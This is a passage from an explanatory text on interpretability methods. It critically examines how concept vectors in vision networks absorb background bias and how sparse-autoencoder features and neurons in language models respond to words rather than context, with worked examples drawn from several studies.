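Here $A_k(u)$ is the activation of filter $k$ at that position and $w_k$ is its weight. The positions where $M(u)$ exceeds 0.5, which means that the score $s(u)$ is positive, form the predicted mask. (Fong and Vedaldi first turn each activation into a one or a zero, depending on whether it exceeds a threshold. Later users often skip this step.) The network itself doesn't change. Training adjusts only the weights, and in its now usual form it minimises a weighted cross-entropy:

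$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_u\Big[\alpha\,G(u)\log M(u)+(1-\alpha)\,(1-G(u))\log\big(1-M(u)\big)\Big]$$

$G(u)$ is 1 inside the outline a person drew and 0 outside it. $\alpha$ is larger for concepts that cover little of the image, so that the many background positions don't outweigh the few positions on the object.

Fong and Vedaldi fit these weights only on images that contain the concept, so every negative example is a piece of the concept's usual surroundings. Each map has hundreds or thousands of positions, so a few photographs provide plenty of data to fit a few hundred weights, but ten photographs show at most ten backgrounds.

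### Why the vector can come to mean "not grass"

Suppose an activation has three components. The first measures wool, the second grass, and the third is 1 everywhere. A position on a sheep gives (1, 0, 1) and a position on the meadow gives (0, 1, 1). Many weight vectors separate the two. When a perfect separation exists, training of this kind tends towards the direction of the shortest vector that scores sheep at 1 or more and meadow at −1 or less. That vector is (1, −1, 0), which gives the absence of grass as much weight as the presence of wool.

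On a road without grass, an empty position has activation (0, 0, 1) and a score of 0, exactly on the threshold. If the texture there slightly resembles wool, making the activation (0.2, 0, 1), the score is 0.2 and the position counts as sheep. The same texture in a meadow would score 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

If the training images also show sheep on roads, the empty road becomes a negative example. The shortest suitable vector is then (2, 0, −1). It still scores sheep at 1 and meadow at −1, but it now scores the empty road at −1 and gives no weight to grass. The network computes the same activations in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the photographs used to fit the vector.

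In this example, each activation depends only on what is at its own position. Real activations also carry traces of their surroundings, so a vector may rely on traces of meadow at the sheep's positions. It would then miss sheep on roads. The lack of roads in its training images also makes it mark pieces of road as sheep. New photographs from the same source would reveal neither error because they would also show meadows. Vitry and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for whole classifiers.

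### Replacing the backgrounds

In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven networks: three convolutional classifiers (VGG16, MobileNetV3-L and EfficientNet-B0), two transformer classifiers (ViT-B-16 and SWIN-T), and two object detectors (YOLOv5s and DETR). They fitted vectors at an early, a middle and a late layer of each network.

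The concepts came from two collections of outlined objects. From Pascal VOC they took 20 concepts, with 50 training and 20 test images each. ImageNetS50 has 50 concepts, with only 10 training and 10 test images each. They cut the objects out along their outlines and gave them new backgrounds in three ways:

- They pasted the object onto a photograph from Places205, a collection of scenes. They had sorted some of its scene types into ten groups, such as "snow", "road" and "indoors".
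- They pasted it onto a Voronoi patchwork. This starts from eight random points and assigns every pixel to the nearest one, which divides the image into eight cells, each filled with a piece of a scene.
- They pasted it onto scenes from Würstchen, a model that generates images from text. They generated 100 images for each of several themes, including jungle, desert, outer space and abstract patterns.

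To score a predicted mask $M$ against the true outline $G$, they used intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}(M,G)=\frac{|M\cap G|}{|M\cup G|}$$

The IoU is the number of positions in both masks divided by the number in at least one. If the object mask and the predicted mask each cover 100 positions and share 80, the IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67. Net2Vec's average IoU was 0.23 at early layers, 0.38 at middle layers and 0.45 at late layers. Schwalbe and colleagues also tested vectors averaged from single-image fits. These vectors scored slightly higher and showed much the same background effects.

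For the first test, they fitted vectors to unaltered photographs and applied them to objects pasted onto Places205 scenes. They report the percentage by which the IoU on one group of backgrounds differs from the IoU on backgrounds drawn from all groups. For "boat", Net2Vec's IoU was 37.9% lower on machinery and 21.1% higher on open land. With these changes, an IoU of 0.45 would fall to 0.28 on machinery and rise to 0.54 on open land. The table gives more of Net2Vec's results at late layers, averaged over the seven networks. The first five concepts are from Pascal VOC and the others from ImageNetS50.

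| Concept | Machinery | Indoors | Road | Open land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | −32.5% | −22.8% | −4.9% | +16.6% |
| Car | −27.5% | −17.8% | −6.8% | +10.3% |
| Cow | −17.9% | −19.1% | +0.2% | +5.4% |
| Cat | −0.3% | +8.4% | +2.1% | −4.2% |
| TV monitor | 0.0% | +5.4% | −1.2% | +1.6% |
| Red fox | −15.4% | −10.0% | −0.9% | +2.7% |
| Grand piano | −23.9% | −13.6% | −6.2% | +6.1% |
| Ballpoint | −32.0% | −17.9% | −8.7% | +14.3% |

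### Clutter or bias

The background clearly affects how well these vectors work. It is less clear that particular backgrounds count as evidence for particular concepts. Of the 70 concepts, 67 did worse on machinery, carbonara and lemon did better, and TV monitor stayed the same. The machinery group contains only engine rooms, which are full of pipes, edges and shadows, and Schwalbe and colleagues suggest that this rich texture may be the cause. The open land group contains badlands and buttes, which are much plainer, so any object pasted there should be easier to outline.

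The average change over the 20 Pascal VOC concepts was −18.3% on machinery and +6.7% on open land. This common pattern accounts for much of the result for "boat". The rest could be a bias specific to boats, or it could be an effect of object size, because false alarms lower IoU more when the object is small.

Two vectors that are equally likely to mark background wrongly can have very different IoU losses in these tables, because the same errors lower IoU more when the object is small. Suppose a vector finds 90% of an object, and the share of background it wrongly marks rises from 5% to 10%. If the object fills half the image, the IoU falls from 0.86 to 0.82, a loss of about 5%. If it fills a tenth of the image, the IoU falls from 0.62 to 0.47, a loss of about 24%. Cats and plates of carbonara often fill the frame, while boats and ladybugs often don't. The IoU for ladybugs fell by 31.4% on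 machinery.

Schwalbe and colleagues argue that an animal should be harder to separate from vegetation, so if its IoU rises on fields, the vector is probably using the field as evidence for the animal. But IoU on fields also rose by 14.8% for trains and 10.3% for ballpoint pens, compared with 3.5% for the red fox. Pens have no particular connection with wheat fields or golf courses, so the gains for animals may only show that fields are plain backgrounds.

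Indoor scenes lowered the IoU for aeroplanes, cows and trains by about a fifth, but raised it for cats, TV monitors, sofas and potted plants, all of which are common in homes. This is better evidence than a drop alone, because neither clutter nor size explains why a background that lowers the IoU for most concepts would raise it for a few. The pattern fits the idea that a concept vector works better against backgrounds like those in its training images.

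This pattern has exceptions. In ImageNetS50, the grand piano lost 13.6% indoors, the table lamp 14.2% and the television 4.1%, while the Siamese cat gained only 1.8%. Cars and street signs did worse on road scenes (−6.8% and −9.7%), although those are their usual surroundings, possibly because the background photographs contain real cars and signs, which count as errors when the vector detects them. Schwalbe and colleagues filtered out backgrounds that might contain the concept, and they don't think the instances that remained fully explain the losses. The same problem may affect the potted plant, which lost 16.5% on gardens and orchards.

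### Animals on roads

Schwalbe and colleagues' main example of a background that causes failures is a wild animal on a road, which a car's detector would need to handle. They list the red fox among the concepts with a noticeable drop on urban scenes such as roads and architecture. But in their table for Net2Vec, the red fox lost 0.9% on roads and 0.3% on architecture, and its losses indoors and on machinery were more than ten times as large.

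Results for other large animals were similar. Across the African elephant, black bear, panda, gibbon, red fox, wild boar and wood rabbit, the change on roads ranged from −2.7% to +0.7%, with an average of −0.9%. The Pascal VOC concepts lost more on average (2.4%), though cows and sheep gained slightly. Among the animals, the clearest losses on roads were for the ladybug (9.5%) and the sulphur butterfly (6.8%), which probably matter little for driving safety.

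The claim is easier to defend as a comparison between roads and fields. The red fox gained 3.5% on fields and the elephant 5.5%, so both vectors did somewhat worse on roads than on fields. But the vectors for cars, pens and pianos also did worse on roads, and by a larger margin. The tables give no margins of error for individual cells, and each ImageNetS50 cell is based on the same ten test photographs for all seven networks, so a change of one or two per cent may well be noise. The text also gives "dining table" as an example of a concept that does better on fields and open land, but in Pascal VOC it lost 0.2% and 1.3% there.

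### Are pasted scenes a fair test?

A fox pasted into an engine room has the wrong lighting, the wrong size and a sharp edge around it. A network that has never processed such an image may compute unusual activations, so a drop in IoU could be caused by the pasting rather than the new background.

Pasting an object onto a new background can raise or lower the IoU. In Pascal VOC, 12 of the 20 concepts did better in their original, unaltered photographs than on arbitrary new backgrounds, including birds (by 21.2%) and sheep (17.5%). Seven did worse, including bottles (18.1%) and chairs (17.0%). Perhaps bottles and chairs usually stand among other household objects, and a new background removes that clutter. The cut edge might also help by marking the outline. It would stand out more against a plain hillside than among pipes, so the difference between machinery and open land may partly reflect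 how visible the edge is.

### Training on random backgrounds

The second test avoids some of these problems because it changes the training images of the vector. Schwalbe and colleagues fitted new vectors to objects on each of the three kinds of replaced background, then compared them with the originals and with one another. They measured the angle between two vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ by cosine similarity:

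$$\mathrm{CosSim}(v_1,v_2)=\frac{v_1^{\mathsf T}v_2}{\lVert v_1\rVert\,\lVert v_2\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the sheep example, the similarity between the vector trained on images of meadows and the one whose training images also included roads is 2/√10, or about 0.63.

Schwalbe and colleagues found clearly different vectors for every pair of training methods. Vectors from the pasted scenes and the Voronoi patchworks, which both use Places205 photographs, were only slightly more similar than those from other pairs. This weakens the evidence for background bias, because both methods randomise the background. Some of the difference between their vectors must have another cause, such as the shapes in the patchwork or instability in the fit. The researchers compare these similarities with each vector's similarity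 to itself, which is always 1. A better reference would be the similarity between two vectors fitted to different samples of unaltered photographs. Two vectors can also point in quite different directions and still produce the same masks if they differ mainly in components that hardly vary in the data.

The vectors trained on random backgrounds clearly outperformed the original vectors on test objects with new backgrounds, and did as well or nearly as well on unaltered photographs. They are therefore unlikely to merely detect cut edges, since unaltered photographs have none. Training on Voronoi patchworks, which also have sharp edges away from the object, worked about as well as training on plain pasted images.

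One new background per training image was enough. Schwalbe and colleagues also tried 4, 8 and 32, which brought no further gain and at first even a slight loss, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from having more training images. An analyst who already has outlines of the objects can run this check with almost no extra work.

The improvement was most visible in early layers. In ViT-B-16, the early layer was the step that turns each square patch into a vector, before any attention. At that point, the vector for a sheep's patch can't contain information about the meadow unless the patch itself shows some meadow, so any background bias must come from the negative examples, as in the sheep example. However, the result is an average over seven networks, and DETR's "early" layer is the last stage of a ResNet-50, where each position can draw on most of the image. In late layers, both causes are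 possible, and IoU alone can't separate them without separate counts of the object positions missed and the background positions wrongly marked.

### Bias in the concept data and bias in the network

When a "sheep" vector fails to detect sheep on roads, the analyst may conclude that the network doesn't recognise them there. The analyst can test this by retraining the vector on images with random backgrounds, leaving the network unchanged. If the new vector detects the sheep, the activations already contained the information, and the original vector failed because of the photographs used to fit it.

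If the new vector fails too, the network is a more likely cause. The network might compute (0, 0, 1) for a sheep on a road, exactly as it does for the empty road, in which case no choice of weights could distinguish the two. But the failure doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the network may represent sheep on roads in a form that a single linear vector can't separate from everything else.

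Schwalbe and colleagues repeated the tests on each group of backgrounds with the retrained vectors. The vectors for cow, dog, dining table, motorbike and person improved consistently, so the researchers conclude that the original training images for these concepts probably had a background bias. The first test would not have singled out all five, since performance for "person" fell by only 6.9% on machinery and changed by less than 3% on every other group. A vector can perform about equally well on all backgrounds but worse than it could on each of them, and detecting this requires comparing it with a vector trained without the bias.

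A successful retrained vector shows that the network's activations contain the concept, but not that the network uses it. A classifier could represent the sheep but still base its "sheep" score mostly on the grass, and randomising the backgrounds in the vector's training images would not change that score.

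## Testing whether a text feature responds to a word or to its surroundings

Tests for text features are more direct than those for image features, because an analyst can change a word's surroundings just by editing the text. Changing the background of a sheep in a photograph requires an outline of the sheep, a second photograph and careful handling of the cut edges. Most text features come from SAEs, which reconstruct the activation of one token at a time. That activation already carries information from earlier text, so a feature can track the word itself, the topic around it, or the word only within a certain topic.

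### Words, topics and words within a topic

A feature can depend on both a word and the topic of the preceding text, even though the encoder reads a single position. Suppose the activation at a token has one component that is 1 if the word is "the" and another that is 1 if the text so far has been mathematical, and each is otherwise 0. A feature adds the two components, subtracts 1.5 and replaces negative results with zero. Its strength is 0.5 on "the" in a proof, but it is inactive on "the" in a recipe or "number" in a proof, because the sum is only 1. If it subtracted 0.5 instead, it would be active in all three cases.

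*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), an early Anthropic study of SAEs on a small language model, called such features "token-in-context" features. One example was a feature for the word "the" in mathematical text. How finely an SAE divides a subject depends partly on the size of its dictionary. As Ronge and colleagues recount, Anthropic later found one "San Francisco" feature in an SAE with 1 million features, two in one with 4 million and eleven in one with 34 million. One reason is that the sparsity penalty is lower when a frequent combination, such as the cow in its meadow, activates one merged feature instead of two separate ones, and a larger dictionary has room for more combinations.

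Four short texts can in principle distinguish the three possibilities. The table shows for which texts a feature would be active at the last word.

| The feature tracks | "coffee" | "poison" | "cup of coffee" | "cup of poison" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "coffee" | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| the phrase before the word | inactive | inactive | active | active |
| "coffee" after that phrase | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |

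All three rows have the same entry under "cup of coffee". An analyst who reads only natural text about coffee will mostly find examples like that one, which don't distinguish the rows.

### The same word with and without its phrase

Ronge and colleagues ran almost exactly this test on the coffee features of Llama 3.1, using SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. A feature in layer 18 has the automatic label "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". As in the middle row of the table, it was inactive on "coffee" alone and active on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" in "cup of poison" and "We drank poison".

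Another feature in the same layer, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on "coffee" whatever came before it, even a string of random letters. It was also active on part of the word "Coffin". A feature in layer 17, with a longer label about coffee's origins and effects, responded to the topic of coffee. It was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa", and only weakly active on "coffee" by itself.

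A second feature related to coffins, in layer 29, is labeled "references to coffee", but Ronge and colleagues conclude that it tracks the letters "coff". When they suppressed it and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature was also not active on the coffee terms in a paragraph about a café, which they link to "coffee" being a single token.

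One counterexample refutes a label that is supposed to hold everywhere, so the text "Coffee" is enough to refute the idea that the drinks feature responds to the word. The poison examples are less decisive, because in "We drank poison" the poison is a drink. A defender of the label could argue that the feature tracks whatever someone drinks or has in a cup, a concept that a person can name. Texts such as "cup of nails" or "the cup of the hip joint" would test that reading, but the published list includes no such texts.

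The test can also identify labels that specify too much context. One feature in layer 18 is automatically labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It was active on "exposure" in a sentence about hearing damage, and just as clearly in one about a photographer's camera settings. Suppressing it made the model avoid the word in a text about photography. The feature therefore seems to respond to the word itself rather than to the context named in its label.

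The test can't show how common each pattern is, because Ronge and colleagues chose their features and phrases by hand and these SAEs have more than a million features, of which three were tested. A word on its own is also an odd input for a language model, since it comes directly after the marker that opens every text and attention has almost nothing to draw on. Some features are far more active on this marker than on any ordinary token. The random letters are a useful control here because they put the word further into the text without giving it a topic. Words placed after "coffee" can't serve as a control for the activation at "coffee", because the model computes it from the text up to that point.

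Lists of isolated words can mislead for the same reason. In a separate test, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit the label of each of five coffee-related features in layer 18, such as "Pinot Noir" and "Cold brew" for the drinks feature. The drinks feature had a summed, rescaled activation of 0.48 on its own ten terms, while three of the other four features scored between 1.89 and 3.38. The phrase test suggests that the drinks feature may have scored low because its terms had no "cup of" or "drank" in front of them, but an analyst who saw only this score could conclude that the label names the wrong topic.

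### Inserting the words that activate a feature most

Handpicking phrases is impractical for hundreds of features, but researchers can instead find the words that activate each feature most strongly, insert them into unrelated text and measure how much the feature's activation changes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to features that other researchers would take to represent reasoning.

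Reasoning features are usually found by comparing two kinds of text. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary texts from the Pile, cut them into pieces of 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece. They kept the 100 features with the largest difference between the two groups. But written-out reasoning also has its own vocabulary ("wait", "but", "let"), so this method would select a feature that tracks one of these words as easily as one that tracks reasoning.

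For every candidate they ranked the words and short word sequences by mean activation in the reasoning texts. They put three top words at the front of an ordinary text, scattered them through it or swapped them for existing words. In other versions they inserted two-word and three-word sequences, or a top word together with the words that often precede it. The measure of change is Cohen's effect size:

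$$\text{effect size}=\frac{\bar a_{\text{inserted}}-\bar a_{\text{original}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference in average peak activation with and without the insertion, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets. If the activations followed bell curves, an effect size of 0.8 would put about 79% of the altered texts above the average original, and an effect size of 0.2 would put about 58% above it. Ma and colleagues call a feature token-driven if its effect size is at least 0.8 and context-dependent if it is below 0.2, with two grades in between. They grade each feature by its strongest result across all versions of the insertion.

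The table gives the share of candidates at each end of the scale for six of their models, with reasoning texts drawn from mathematical problems and from general questions.

| Model and layer | Maths: large effect | Maths: negligible | General: large effect | General: negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 22 | 23% | 55% | 33% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 27 | 66% | 11% | 39% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 | 46% | 23% | 25% | 41% |
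| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 37% | 17% | 26% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 21 | 8% | 54% | 6% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 13 | 2% | 44% | 1% | 57% |

In the fourteen main configurations, which use the first three models in the table, 45% to 90% of the candidates respond to inserted words, counting even the weakest grade. Between 23% and 66% show a large effect, compared with at most 8% in the older Gemma-2 models. The result varies greatly with the model and its SAE, and the headline figure of 90% shouldn't be quoted without saying that it includes the weakest grade.

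A large effect refutes the claim that the feature needs reasoning in order to be active. It doesn't show that the feature ignores reasoning. Suppose a feature has strength 3 on "wait" in a story about a bus stop and strength 10 where a writer withdraws a step in a proof. Inserting "wait" into ordinary text raises the peak from about 0 to 3, which may well be several standard deviations, and the feature counts as token-driven. The remaining difference between 3 and 10 never enters the calculation. The averages suggest that this matters more in some models than in others. For Llama-3.1-8B with maths problems, insertion shifts the candidates by 0.91 standard deviations on average, about as much as genuine reasoning texts do (0.85). For Gemma-2-9B the figures are 0.29 and 0.71. (The standard deviations come from different sets of texts, so the comparison is rough.)

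The grades also need careful interpretation because some insertions include a phrase. The drinks feature from Llama 3.1 would probably stay inactive if the word "wine" were scattered through a text, but become active if the insertions included "cup of" before it. Because the grade depends on the strongest version, the feature would be graded token-driven, although the phrase test shows that it depends on the preceding words. "Token-driven" therefore means that a few words are sufficient, including words that serve as context for one another. A "context-dependent" feature has only failed to respond to these particular insertions, and the test does not identify the context it needs.

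For these remaining features, Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. Given a feature's top words and some reasoning samples, Gemini proposed a pattern and wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the feature. It also paraphrased the reasoning samples to try to remove the activation. A text without reasoning succeeded if it reached half of the feature's highest activation on the original samples, and a paraphrase succeeded if it stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The search stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds. None of the 248 features in the main configurations qualified as a reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic phrasing.

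Unlike insertion, the paraphrases show that a feature can be inactive while the reasoning is still there. But it is easy to fail a test that requires only three counterexamples from a determined search. The Llama feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms" is a fairly good coffee feature, yet it would have trouble with this test too, since it already reacted to "Coffin". The failure rate on ordinary texts would be a better measure of how wrong the reasoning label is. Another weakness is that the same language model wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict.

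Ma and colleagues also derive a reason why an SAE might represent the recurring word and lose the rest. They model the activation in a reasoning text as

$$x = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait" and $a$ its strength. The vector $g$ stands for all the different ways of wording and ordering an argument. It is random, has an expected squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, each at right angles to the rest and to $v_1$. The dictionary is as good as it could be, because its columns are exactly these $k$ directions. Minimising the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of absolute strengths then has a simple solution. It moves every strength towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and drops those that were smaller than that.

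With $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.75. If the variation has 4 directions, its typical strength in each is 0.5, and about 42% of its squared length remains. If it has 100 directions, its typical strength in each is 0.1, well below the cut-off of 0.25, and about 0.2% remains. In that case the features contain almost only the cue, even though the cue and the variation were equally large in the activation.

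The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that different arguments have nothing in common except the cue. If the network had a direction that was active in every argument, however worded, a sparse dictionary could keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". The derivation therefore explains how a sparse dictionary could end up with word features if reasoning varies this much between arguments. It does not show that reasoning in real networks does vary this much, which has to be tested empirically.

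In a small steering experiment, Ma and colleagues pushed Gemma-3-12B along three of the candidate features, each at twice its highest activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or as degradations, and the first two are clearly degradations. A strong push in almost any direction might lower accuracy by a similar amount, so the drops are weak evidence about what the features represent.

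### Removing features that fire on a single word

If many features follow words, the next question is whether the model needs them. Cho and colleagues found that deleting features that fire on a single word, the extreme case, lowers that word's logit in most layers. How this result bears on context depends on how they chose and removed the features.

The test for single-word features uses the 20 tokens that activate a feature most strongly. The second-highest activation must be at least 30% lower than the highest, and at least 60% of the 20 tokens must be forms of the same word. It must be a whole word, so a feature for the fragment "coff" would fail. A feature would pass if its top two activations were 10 and 6 and 14 of its 20 tokens were "coffee". In GPT-2 Small, 364 of 294,912 features passed, nine-tenths of them in the first layer.

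A feature for "the" in mathematical text could easily satisfy the 60% rule, because the rule doesn't count occurrences of "the" where the feature is inactive. The rule can't separate the first row of the earlier table from the last. For the Llama SAEs, Cho and colleagues checked that all 2,872 features selected in another way were active on their word at least once in 4,096 sequences. This is a sensible check for dead features, but to rule out context dependence they would have to count how often the word occurs without the feature being active.

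To remove a feature, Cho and colleagues subtract its contribution, $f_j(x)\,d_j$, from the activation wherever the feature is active, and then run the rest of the model. They record the change in the logit of the feature's own word and average it over all those positions. The controls are other features of the same SAE with similar strength. For this experiment they selected features whose direction $d_j$ lies close to the word's input vector. In a model that uses the same vectors to read and to predict words, subtracting such a direction lowers the word's logit almost by construction, so they also compared the features with others that were equally close to an input vector. The effect remained significant in eight of nine combinations of layer and SAE.

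The effects are often small, though. For content nouns, which make up about half of the features, the average change in the logit was −0.063, which lowers the odds of the noun against any word with an unchanged logit by 6%. Only 13% of these features changed the logit by more than 0.1. For numbers and digits, the average change was −0.522, which lowers the odds by 41%.

The choice of SAE also matters. In Gemma-3-1B, deletion had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope SAEs and in 18 of 25 with SAEs of a different design. In the two models with LlamaScope SAEs, the word's rank among the predictions read directly from the same layer stayed within twice its value before deletion for 96% to 98% of the features. Other parts of the activation evidently carried much the same information, so a feature can respond reliably to a word and still make little difference when removed.

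Removing word features can show that they are not mere artefacts of the SAE, but because the results are averaged, it can't show that their effect is independent of context. A feature that lowers the logit by 1 in two sentences and by 0 in eight has the same average effect as one that lowers it by 0.2 in all ten. The measure is also narrow. The logits at the position of "coffee" are scores for the next word, so the test measures how strongly the model expects "coffee" to come again and would not detect an effect on "beans" or "cup".

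### One word in two senses

Ambiguous words keep the same spelling while their meaning changes, so they are the closest text equivalent of pasting the same object onto two backgrounds. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi et al., 2025) uses such words to evaluate SAEs. It compares pairs of texts that share a word and checks whether the word's most active feature differs when the senses differ and stays the same when they agree.

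The test needs both pairs with different senses and pairs with the same sense. An SAE with a new top feature for every sentence would get every different-sense pair right, and one whose top feature responded only to the spelling would get every same-sense pair right. But comparing only top features can miss a distinction the SAE makes. Suppose "bank" activates a word feature at strength 5 in both senses, plus a finance feature at 2 in one and a river feature at 2 in the other. The top feature is the same in both texts, so the pair counts as a failure even though the full list of features separates the senses.

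Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, read the raw components of the activation instead of using an SAE. They presented each vocabulary item alone, preceded only by the opening marker, and recorded the sign of every component. For a concept with 50 example words, they looked for components whose sign distinguishes these words from the rest of the vocabulary. A token's score for the concept is the share of those components that have the expected sign. Because the method selects components using words without surrounding text, it is well suited to measuring what changes when that text is added.

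The scores separated members of a concept from other words almost perfectly on isolated tokens, with an AUC (the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member) above 0.99 in all four models. In running text, the AUC fell to between 0.82 and 0.96, and only about 58% of the components kept the concept's sign. Those that flipped mostly had small values. The concepts are therefore still recognisable in context, but with clearly more errors than in isolated tokens.

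Nalagatla and colleagues compared the same ambiguous word in two texts, one where it has the concept's sense and one where it has another. The score was higher in the matching text in 69% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, with 40 to 70 cases per model. Chance would give 50%, and a result of at least 28 out of 40 would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The patterns therefore do not respond only to spelling, even though Nalagatla and colleagues found them without using any context.

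The test only requires a concept to score higher in the text where it fits. If "bank" matches 62% of the components for money in a financial text and 58% in a text about rivers, the case counts as correct. Yet someone using a 55% threshold would find "money" in both texts, and someone using a 65% threshold would find it in neither. The 17% to 31% of cases that failed this test are also hard to interpret, because the activation may contain the right sense in components that the method didn't select.

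Another approach examines the entire activation by turning it into a picture. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) used models that generate both text and images. They took the activation at a chosen word and rescaled it to match the average and spread of activations at the layer where they would insert it. At that layer, they used it to replace the activation at "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing", and the model drew an image. The method needs no additional training. They tested it on 12 ordinary nouns, and the pictures were recognisable for all 12 at the chosen insertion layer.

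The test used 20 words with two meanings, such as "seal" for the animal and the wax stamp. For each word, one sentence used both senses, with hints at the intended sense before each use, and a second sentence reversed the order of the senses. Three image-recognition models named the main subject of each drawing. A meaning counted as correct if at least two of these models agreed on it in at least two of three drawings, and a sentence succeeded only if both meanings were correct. BAGEL scored 12.5 out of 20, while Show-o2, SenseNova-U1 and HunyuanImage-3.0 each scored 15.

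To estimate chance performance, Braun and colleagues repeatedly swapped the two intended meanings at random and rescored the same pictures. This gave success rates of 31% to 38%, about half of each model's actual rate. Random swapping would halve the rate on average if no picture showed the two meanings the wrong way round, so nearly all the errors must have been of another kind, such as showing the same meaning twice or no recognisable object.

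The pictures show that an ambiguous word has different activations in its two senses. This test doesn't require a dictionary of features or a list of candidate concepts, but it can't identify which feature or direction carries the difference. A wrong picture is weak evidence, because the drawing part of the model may be unable to use information that the text part uses. Three of the models often correctly answered questions about what a pronoun referred to, while the picture drawn from the pronoun showed the wrong object. The information must have been somewhere in the model, though perhaps at another word.

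Models have more trouble drawing the context when the word doesn't name the object. In a further test, two questions describe different things but end their descriptions with the same word, such as "trunk" for an elephant and a tree. Both pictures were right for only 2 of 30 such pairs in BAGEL and 8 of 30 in Show-o2, the best of the four models. Still, the surroundings clearly affect the picture. In a comparison over three models with new questions, the activation of a word such as "animal", taken from a question about the largest land animal, produced the unnamed object in 33% of cases, compared with 3% when the plain word was written into the drawing request.

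### What a label made from top examples leaves out

Automatic labels usually come from a language model that is given texts in which a feature is active. These texts can show what the active cases have in common, but often only the inactive cases show that the feature depends on context. If the drinks feature is active on "a cup of coffee" and "we drank wine", the obvious common element is drinks. To detect that the surrounding phrase matters, the labelling model would need a text in which "coffee" occurs and the feature is inactive.

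The scoring step doesn't reliably catch the omission. For example, the feature might be active 50 times in 1,000 tokens of test text, always after "cup of" or "drank", and the word might be a drink in 48 of these cases. A second model given the label "drinks" predicts activity on these 48 words and on 12 drinks mentioned elsewhere. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is 0.87, so the label looks good. If the test text contained no drinks elsewhere, the correlation would be 0.98. A label that mentioned the preceding words would score 1, but little would lead the labelling model to produce one.

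Selecting only the examples that activate a feature most strongly can also hide most of its activity. Ronge and colleagues list a feature in layer 15, labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", that is active on 96.67% of all tokens. The label might fit the feature's strongest activations, but it can't describe when the feature is active.

For features that follow one word, the label can make the opposite mistake and name a topic when naming the word would be enough. Cho and colleagues found that the automatic label contained the word for 64% of their single-word features in GPT-2 Small, compared with 8% for the other features. Some of the remaining 36% may still have good labels, since "definite articles" describes a feature for "the" without containing that word. Others may resemble the "exposure" feature, whose label mentions hazards, presumably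 because hazards were common in the texts given to the labelling model.

Features that behave differently can also have the same label. Llama 3.1 has three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, all labeled "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues prompted the model with "My favorite drink is" and amplified each feature by a factor of 5. With the layer 19 feature amplified, the model wrote a fluent paragraph about coffee, and with the layer 6 feature, it repeated the word "coffee" over and over. When they amplified the layer 29 feature, which is for "coff", the model went on recommending margaritas and mojitos.

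## Explanations that hold only for the data they were found in

An analyst can test an explanation by changing the text around a word one phrase at a time, or by switching to another collection of texts, which changes all of it at once. With a new collection, the analyst doesn't have to guess which words matter. Researchers used this second test to overturn labels for parts of a language model before SAEs became a common source of features.

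### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They read the sentences that most activate single components of its last layer, which they call neurons. For neuron 221, the top sentences from any one dataset would have supported a confident label, but the pattern differed between datasets. The top sentences from the website Quora asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. Those from novels described a character taking something out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

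To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT without training it further. The fourth corpus was a random sample of Wikipedia. BERT puts a marker at the start of every sentence, and they used the activation at this marker to represent the whole sentence. This activation is a vector of 768 numbers, each of which is called a neuron. For comparison, they drew random directions in the same space and ranked the sentences by their inner product with each direction.

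Two annotators then read each set of ten sentences and looked for a property shared by at least three of them. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the set contained top sentences or a random sample.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
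| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns are real, since random draws seldom have them. But they aren't evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit of BERT, because directions with random weights produce such patterns just as well.

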